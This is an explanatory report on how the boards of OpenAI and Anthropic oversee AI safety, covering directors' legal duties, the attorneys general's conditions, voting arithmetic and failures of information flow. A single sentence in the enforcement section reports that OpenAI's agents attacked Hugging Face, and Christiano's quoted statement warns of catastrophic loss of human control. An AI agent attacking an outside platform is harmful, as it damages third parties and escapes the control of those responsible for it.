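# Board oversight of AI labs: how boards with a safety mandate stay informed and act

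## What these boards are and whom they oversee

In board oversight of AI labs, company directors supervise the executives who build and sell advanced AI. In an ordinary company, the directors answer to shareholders. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have added a body whose legal purpose is public benefit. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have the right to elect a majority of its directors. Most other developers of the most capable models, including Google and Meta, have no such body.

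These bodies have few members, and most of them have other jobs. They do not train or test the models themselves, so what they can do about safety depends on the information they get from inside the company and their powers to act on it.

### Boards, management and public missions

A board sits between a company's owners and its staff. As Anthropic put it when it announced its trust in 2023, the board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. The chief executive and senior staff, together called management, run the company day to day. They decide which model to train next, who tests it and how long the tests last. Directors approve the largest decisions, question management about the rest, and can replace the chief executive.

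Normally, only shareholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for failing in their duties, and companies often pay directors in stock to align the two groups' interests. Anthropic's case for changing this is based on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate price and terms with an AI developer, but the public has no contract with it and so can't charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic's founders thought AI might produce larger externalities than any earlier technology, including threats to humanity, and that law and custom had not adapted. On that view, a board accountable only to shareholders would do a poor job of protecting everyone else.

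One remedy is a different legal form, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, both take this form. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed such concerns against the price.

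The public benefit corporation is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form lets directors balance public interests against profit but makes them accountable only to shareholders. Public benefit is also far harder to measure than profit. Publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than the AI developers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

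A mission body is supposed to fill this gap by letting people who care how directors behave, for some reason other than profit, choose them. Anthropic had rare, extreme decisions in mind for its trust, such as whether executives have good reason to check a new model carefully for catastrophic risks when a rival is about to launch first. It did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commerce, where it thought safety and profit mostly align.

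### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints and removes the members of OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation also owns a large equity stake in the Group, so it gains when the business does well. This structure dates from a recapitalisation in October 2025, which followed about a year of review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the Group.

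The two boards have mostly the same members. As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the Group's board, and Bret Taylor chaired both. These dual directors know the business at first hand, which helps them considerably in overseeing it. But if the Group's board misjudges a risk, the people on the Foundation's board who would have to correct it are largely the same people who misjudged it.

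Paul Christiano, appointed on 9 September 2026, is one of the two exceptions. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and would attend the Group's board as a non-voting observer. The SSC is chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees, so he is one of the few people to have served on oversight bodies at both companies.

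In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it met the challenge. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results that they can verify.

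A footnote to the announcement commits Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", to recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. He holds that post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models, so the recusal appears to cover only his government work. If so, he can still examine OpenAI matters for the committee.

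The SSC was at first much closer to management. OpenAI's board formed it on 28 May 2024, six months after the directors of the time had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI had reinstated him. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Taylor as chair, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five technical and policy staff also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness, so executives helped to supervise their own work. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce the first set. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. On 16 September, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman but without Altman (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee and the full board received authority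 to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The company's leadership would still brief the committee on the safety evaluations.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has one board of directors. The trust is separate from the board and owns a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but gives it no claim on profits. The trustees own no equity in Anthropic either, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in July. The trust is therefore more separate from the company's financial results than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI's. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and has to act through the directors it elects.

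Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, compares this process to the way a nonprofit hospital's board replaces its members. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues reconsider them often.

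Four people held trusteeships in late October 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Anthropic announced that month

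The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The body is meant to be independent of management, so it is awkward that a trustee went straight from overseeing management to joining it.

None of the four made a career in AI safety research, unlike Christiano, who was one of the first trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's share prospectus and concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That fairly describes the members' backgrounds, but those backgrounds matter less if the directors they elect can judge technical risk or hire people who can.

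The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic then listed seven directors. The trust had appointed four of them: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat.

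According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name loops (2026), Kreps was no longer on the board by 7 October and his seat was empty. The trust's directors had therefore lost their majority, with three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The trust still had the right to a majority, but until it filled the seat, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties under the company's charter at the time.

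### What the stock market changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new public shareholders have little say over the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors through its special share, and the seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote on other matters, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These matters include electing the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats.

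The trust may not fully control its fourth board seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary of Associated Press reporting, the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whom it can neither seat nor remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, and anyone relying on it should check the charter. If it is right, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, and its majority depends on a committee of the board it is supposed to oversee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such committees but exempts a "controlled company", which Anthropic is because of the trust's power over the board.

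The same filing disclosed that the board had a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen. Hastings was the lead independent director. The trust's influence should grow when most of the founders have left and their special share lapses. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change or end the trust without its consent. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

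OpenAI has not gone public. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that safety and alignment should come first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). By November, its president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would be ready in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). A listing could strain the Foundation's position. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI found that its structure lowered its valuation and asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

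### The models under oversight

Much of what a safety committee judges concerns a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. Before a release, staff run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, with the most attention to abilities that could cause serious harm. A tester might have the model try to break into a practice computer network or correct a faulty laboratory procedure, then compare its work with that of human experts.

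A model with a dangerous ability may still be safe enough to release if the company surrounds it with safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block harmful answers, limits on who may use it, and security against theft of the model. Companies try to decide in advance how much protection a given ability requires. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A company's safety framework is the written policy that sets these thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Directors can use the framework to hold management to a standard that management accepted before it faced the pressure of a launch date.

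A company usually publishes a system card with a new model, reporting on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2024 cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview covered its own risk evaluations, its safeguards, and the results of red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. A director who first learns of a risk from the system card finds out no sooner than the public. For o1, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the evaluation results and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was fit for launch.

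Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any public release. Staff may use the model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Internal deployment is Christiano's main worry. OpenAI has predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano guesses that this will take between several months and several years, and he thinks six months of such automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan also depends on AI that improves AI. A model's most consequential use could therefore begin before anyone has asked a board to consider its release.

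## The duties and powers a board can rely on

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the basic duties of their directors. Other duties and powers come from the conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and from Anthropic's charter and its agreements with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director who wants to see a document or stop a release needs to know which of these sources confers the right, because a director can exercise some rights alone but needs a vote for others.

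### Care, loyalty and access to records

Directors owe their corporation two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Courts presume that informed directors with no personal stake in a decision made it properly, and they rarely second-guess the result. Directors also rarely pay damages for carelessness, because courts find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence, and Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages even then. The charter cannot exempt them from damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

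Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, any director, even a lone dissenter, may inspect the corporation's books and records without a board vote, for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

At OpenAI, though, a Foundation director's right of inspection covers only the Foundation's records, and most test results and incident logs presumably belong to the Group. The nine directors who sit on both boards can ask for those as directors of the Group. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and have no such right. They depend on the access the Foundation has secured by contract, or on a Group director who is willing to ask.

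Section 141(e) of the same law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, committees and outside experts. Directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. This lets a director with no training in machine learning rely on expert reports when voting on a frontier model. The section doesn't protect a director who knew of a good reason to doubt the report.

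### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight addresses the risk that a board decides carefully on everything put before it but never hears about the worst problem in the company. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out the duty in *Caremark* (1996), and the state's Supreme Court made it part of the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports central risks to them, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, so most of these claims fail early.

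*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and nearly ran out of cash. A shareholder sued the directors, using company records to show how little they had known. Management had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no rule requiring management to report problems. Management had given the board some favourable news but none of the alarming results.

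Blue Bell replied that it followed food-safety regulations and that management regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that neither could substitute for a good-faith effort by the directors to monitor food safety at board level, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The board's audit committee considered mainly financial risks. No committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not discuss it regularly. Management reported on safety when it chose to, often in terms of production schedules and cost, and employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors. The court let the shareholders pursue their claim that the board had no real reporting system.

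It also let them proceed on the claim that directors had ignored a warning. After the first crash, in October 2018, the board treated the accident largely as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The second crash came in March 2019.

Neither court held a director liable. Both ruled before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The rulings still give boards a fairly concrete standard. A central risk needs a regular place on the board's agenda, a board member responsible for it, and a rule about what management must report. The minutes should record the discussion, since in both cases the judges drew inferences from minutes that recorded none. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that the duty also extends to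 officers, who must report serious warnings within their own areas.

For an AI developer, the obvious counterpart to food or aircraft safety is the behaviour and security of its frontier models. Oversight claims have done best where a company broke the law, while judges have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, makes this less of an obstacle to claims about model safety. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own safety framework. A breach of the framework can therefore be a breach of the law, which is the kind of risk courts most clearly expect a board to monitor.

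The position of nonprofit directors is less settled. According to OpenAI's early filings (2017), the Foundation is a non-stock corporation, so it has no shareholders. Delaware applies most of its corporation law to such corporations. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held a charity's directors to the fiduciary standards of corporate law, with a special duty to advance the charity's purpose and protect its assets. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so it very probably binds Foundation directors too. But shareholders brought the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, and the Foundation has no shareholders to bring a similar suit. The same people face a more ordinary legal risk as directors of the Group, because its shareholders, including the Foundation, can sue on its behalf.

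### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), here called the California memorandum, contains most of the powers and limits specific to OpenAI. OpenAI accepted its terms on 27 October 2025, and in return California agreed not to object to the recapitalisation. Seven of the memorandum's clauses matter most to a director.

**Appointment and removal (clause 2).** The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. It holds these powers through special Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Under clause 7, the Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

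Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation could make such a vote very hard to win with the 26% stake it held at the recapitalisation. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation voted against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Later fundraising may have cut the stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to roughly 86%. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

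**Safety decisions on the mission alone (clause 8).** On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that, by default, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation creates one. OpenAI Group's certificate now does so for safety and security.

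The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues". A decision to release a model with dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but decisions about the size of the testing budget, a launch timetable or political lobbying may not. Whoever classifies a decision therefore determines which duty applies. Directors can reduce this problem by agreeing on the categories before a launch gives anyone a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

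**The committee's approval right (clause 9).** The SSC must remain a committee of the Foundation, and the Group must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The clause ties this right to the committee's practice before the recapitalisation and preserves the authority that OpenAI's board gave the committee in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract, so outsiders can't tell exactly what needs the committee's approval, though a director can ask to see both documents.

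**Halting a release (clause 11).** The SSC can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit release. The committee has already used this power to delay releases, as Kolter testified in 2026.

It is uncertain whether the committee can stop training or internal deployment. Clause 9 covers oversight of "model development and deployment", and training is surely part of development. An approval right over all actions relating to safety would naturally include a dangerous training run. But oversight is not the same as a veto, and clause 11 mentions stopping only a release, so a lawyer for management could argue that the committee can do no more than halt a release. It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes use by OpenAI's own staff or only use by customers.

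OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internally deployed models and calls for a halt to further development at its highest capability threshold. That helps the committee's case, but the framework is a company policy that OpenAI can revise. The Foundation's board could remove the doubt by passing a resolution that the SSC's powers extend to training and internal deployment, with a matching amendment to the contract. Clause 11 would require it to give California advance notice of a material change.

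**The chair's access to the Group's board (clause 10).** The chair of the SSC must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the Group's. The chair can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and receives all the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about the safety and security of AI. Clause 10 doesn't entitle the chair to information that management hasn't given those directors, such as details of an incident. The clause covers only the chair. Christiano's seat as an observer on the Group's board comes from OpenAI's announcement, not from the memorandum.

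**Staff and research (clause 13).** This clause contains the wider right of access. The Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Group can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. Access to research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which might justify precautions such as confidentiality rules but isn't a ground for refusing access altogether.

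A board could use this clause to make a strong case for engineers to examine a model on its behalf, or for full-time SSC staff. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. During *Musk v. Altman*, Bret Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. This description omits the job that the memorandum gives the Foundation, though it may reflect how the two divide their daily work.

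**Notice to the attorney general (clause 19).** The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review these proposals at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. The notice rules for changes to the SSC are weaker. A material change to its authority requires advance notice, but no set number of days. If its contract with the Group is amended, OpenAI only has to send California the new terms promptly, which could mean after the change.

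Delaware's conditions largely match California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same control over directors, the same mission-only rule for safety and the same power to halt a release above the thresholds. It also lists the chair's right to observe and the Foundation's access to staff and research. Delaware did not require OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. Its conditions do not settle whether the SSC can stop training or internal use. The wording is so similar that a director gains little from choosing between the two documents, but the second set of conditions makes OpenAI answerable to a second official.

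### Counting the votes at OpenAI

Most of the Foundation's powers require its board to act together. The board has eleven directors, so a simple majority is six. If removing a Group director takes a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine dual directors to join them. They would also need four to win a dispute over access under clause 13.

The memorandum does not specify the vote, so this calculation depends on the bylaws. Under the nonprofit's initial bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any fellow director at any time, with or without cause, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a *Wired* article. Four of the six directors could therefore remove Sam Altman in 2023. Those bylaws governed the nonprofit's own directors and may since have been replaced.

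The number of votes needed also depends on attendance. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. If six of the eleven directors attended, four could act, and the two independent members would need only two dual directors to join them. Acting in writing without a meeting is much harder because every director has to consent. Altman is a director of the Foundation, so he could block any written resolution against management by not signing it.

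Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are in a stronger position on the SSC. If Christiano's arrival is the only change to its membership since September 2024, the committee has two such directors, Kolter and Christiano, and three who sit on both boards. On a majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need one of the other three to halt a release. The full board could presumably overrule the committee or reduce its powers, but it would have to notify California before any material reduction.

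Dismissing the chief executive follows a different rule. The Group's bylaws of October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of court documents in the business newsletter Shopifreaks. The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness, so a director should check the bylaws directly. If the Group's board consists of the nine dual directors, eight are not employees, so six would have to vote for dismissal and three could block it. The Foundation could still replace those three, if it had the votes.

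### The dispute over dual directors

Critics think these calculations wrongly assume that the boards are independent of each other. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise Not For Private Gain, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the overlap between the boards greatly weakens the power to hire and fire the Group's directors, because directors who sit on both would have to dismiss themselves or their closest colleagues. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirement by appointing Christiano but had missed its intent.

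The same critics point to directors' business interests. In September 2026, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a large OpenAI customer through its Poe platform. Altman had personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the *Report Card*. Clause 15 of the memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but lets the Group's board judge whether an outside interest could compromise a director.

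A director who sits on both OpenAI boards would normally have conflicting duties, to a charitable mission on one and to shareholders on the other. Clause 8 of OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general removes that conflict on safety and security issues by requiring both boards to consider only the mission. Clause 21 requires these directors to take annual training on what they owe to each board. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly offsets the overlap between the boards, because the attorneys general can continue to enforce it.

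This reply deals well with conflicting duties but much less well with conflicting interests. A director whose company depends on OpenAI's products still has a reason to hope that the next model ships on time, whatever the certificate allows the director to consider. Training that explains the duty can't remove that reason, and the Group's own chief compliance officer helps to deliver the training. Clause 8 also doesn't make it easier for directors to recognise a mistake they have already made on the other board.

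Appointing more Foundation-only directors would help with most of this, but not all. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds a warrant in addition to its stake in the Group, which entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. As a more immediate remedy, it proposed that the SSC record its reasons when it makes each important decision. Without these records, an attorney general would find it very hard to show that a director had considered money when the law allowed only the mission to be considered.

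### The powers of Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's trustees have fewer conflicts of this kind and narrower powers. They do not approve models or halt releases. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust began with the right to elect one of five directors and would gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised money. It now has the right to elect a majority of a larger board.

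With seven directors, a board decision needs four votes. If the Trust controls four seats, its appointees can outvote the founders and the investors together, but only if all four agree. If it freely controls only three, as HeadTopics suggested, those three need a fourth director's vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special share. If a majority decides, four founders can choose who fills the remaining seats.

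KSL reported that the board will divide into three groups, whose members will serve three-year terms, once most of the founders have left. If this applies to the Trust's directors, the trustees could need years to change the board through ordinary elections. Their power to remove a director between elections would then matter more.

The trustees are not directors, so they have no director's right to inspect records. Instead, a contract lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, and Anthropic's charter entitles them to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. The company can withhold information for some purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but according to Morley and colleagues, the company applies them. At OpenAI, by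 contrast, the Foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute over access.

The directors the Trust elects do have full inspection rights. A trustee who is refused information may therefore do better to ask one of them, particularly a member of the board's safety and risk committee. But directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so they can't simply hand over whatever they find.

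Anthropic's directors also work under a looser standard than OpenAI's. Even on safety, they must weigh shareholders' interests alongside the public purpose. The trustees' purpose likewise combines profit with the mission. NDTV Profit noted that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. The law permits Anthropic to make that choice, whereas OpenAI's directors cannot use shareholders' losses to justify refusing a delay that the mission requires on safety grounds.

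The Trust is also easier for shareholders to change. They can amend its terms with the trustees' consent, and a supermajority can overrule the trustees, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe against the trustees' own actions. The required supermajority increases over time, but they give no figure. The trustees and directors could also amend the terms by agreement, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A trustee should know the current threshold and how many votes the founders and employees hold towards it, because an unpopular decision could put the Trust at risk.

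### Who can enforce the mandate against a board

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the state takes on that role. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets there. Either can ask a court to intervene if Foundation directors breach their duties. Not For Private Gain interprets such a breach to include failing to remove Group directors who undermine the mission, or an SSC decision to allow a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

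The California memorandum is a contract that the state can enforce in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without California's agreement. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the Group must be available to meet it every quarter. The clause doesn't provide for separate meetings with the SSC, so the state may hear about safety mainly from management unless the attorney general's office asks to meet the SSC.

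Attorneys general have many other duties and may prefer to negotiate, but they do act. California opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and filed a lawsuit that November.

The arrangements at Anthropic rely more on private enforcement. The Trust has a purpose but no named beneficiaries, and its agreement authorises the company and certain long-standing shareholders to enforce it. The Trust is supposed to restrain these parties, so they are more likely to act against trustees who interfere too much than against those who do too little. Delaware also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to make directors balance its public purpose against profit. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed many more investors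 to sue, although few of them have a financial reason to do so.

Private plaintiffs rarely succeed against a nonprofit's board. Musk was unusually well placed to sue because he had co-founded OpenAI and given it much of its early money. In *Musk v. Altman*, he claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation he had funded into a commercial business. Obsolete reported that the judge had indicated before the trial that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the case. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The result therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether its present structure is adequate. The case is useful to other boards mainly for its sworn testimony about what OpenAI's directors were told.

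A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the jury had considered whether Musk was wronged, but that whether the public was wronged mattered more. It proposed that courts examine how companies make their most consequential AI decisions, as they already examine how a board sells a company or dismisses a chief executive. Companies would audit their own compliance and report the results to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act. *Marchand* already requires a board to at least try to learn about the company's central risks. The proposal would go further by letting courts review the quality of a board's process even when the directors had acted in good faith.

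## Why information fails to reach the board

A director's right to inspect records is of little use until the director knows there is something to look for, and that information can reach directors indirectly. At OpenAI, executives gave different accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, needed a review by the Deployment Safety Board. This was an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to check risky models before release. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, heard one account from Sam Altman and another from Jason Kwon, the general counsel. She gave screenshots to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who put them in a memo for three fellow directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he did not know whether the panel had ever reviewed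 the model.

### Where information gets lost

Management usually writes the agenda and the papers for a board meeting. Directors can ask about anything, but they mostly discuss the material they are given, so they can miss a serious matter even if no one lies. Management may leave a launch off the agenda because it considers the launch routine. It may also report in a one-page summary that testing is finished and leave out a test that went badly.

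Wrong information about a company's procedures does lasting harm, because directors who believe that every model gets a safety review have no reason to ask about a particular one. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, said on a podcast that Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked (reported in Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*).

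Directors also have little time. Sutskever testified that he saw Tasha McCauley, another director, at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. He thought that Toner had not attended every meeting in person, and he had not dealt with either of them often. The nonprofit had no staff to read material for them. Elon Musk's lawyer asked Altman why it had employed nobody full-time until shortly before the lawsuit. Altman replied that its wealth was in shares it could not readily sell and that it had only recently become able to make grants, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). That explains why the nonprofit had no grantmakers, but not why it had no one to help it supervise the AI company it controlled.

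Few directors can judge the technical evidence, so more documents would not have solved the problem. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. An expert may therefore find test results inconclusive, and a non-expert can't tell whether that is because the science is immature or because the testers did a poor job. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The appointments of Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have since partly addressed that concern.

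The problem extends beyond AI safety. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Greg Brockman had invested. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy about what she called a "major bet on a speculative technology". The directors knew from the disclosures who stood to gain, but they still had to judge whether the technology would work.

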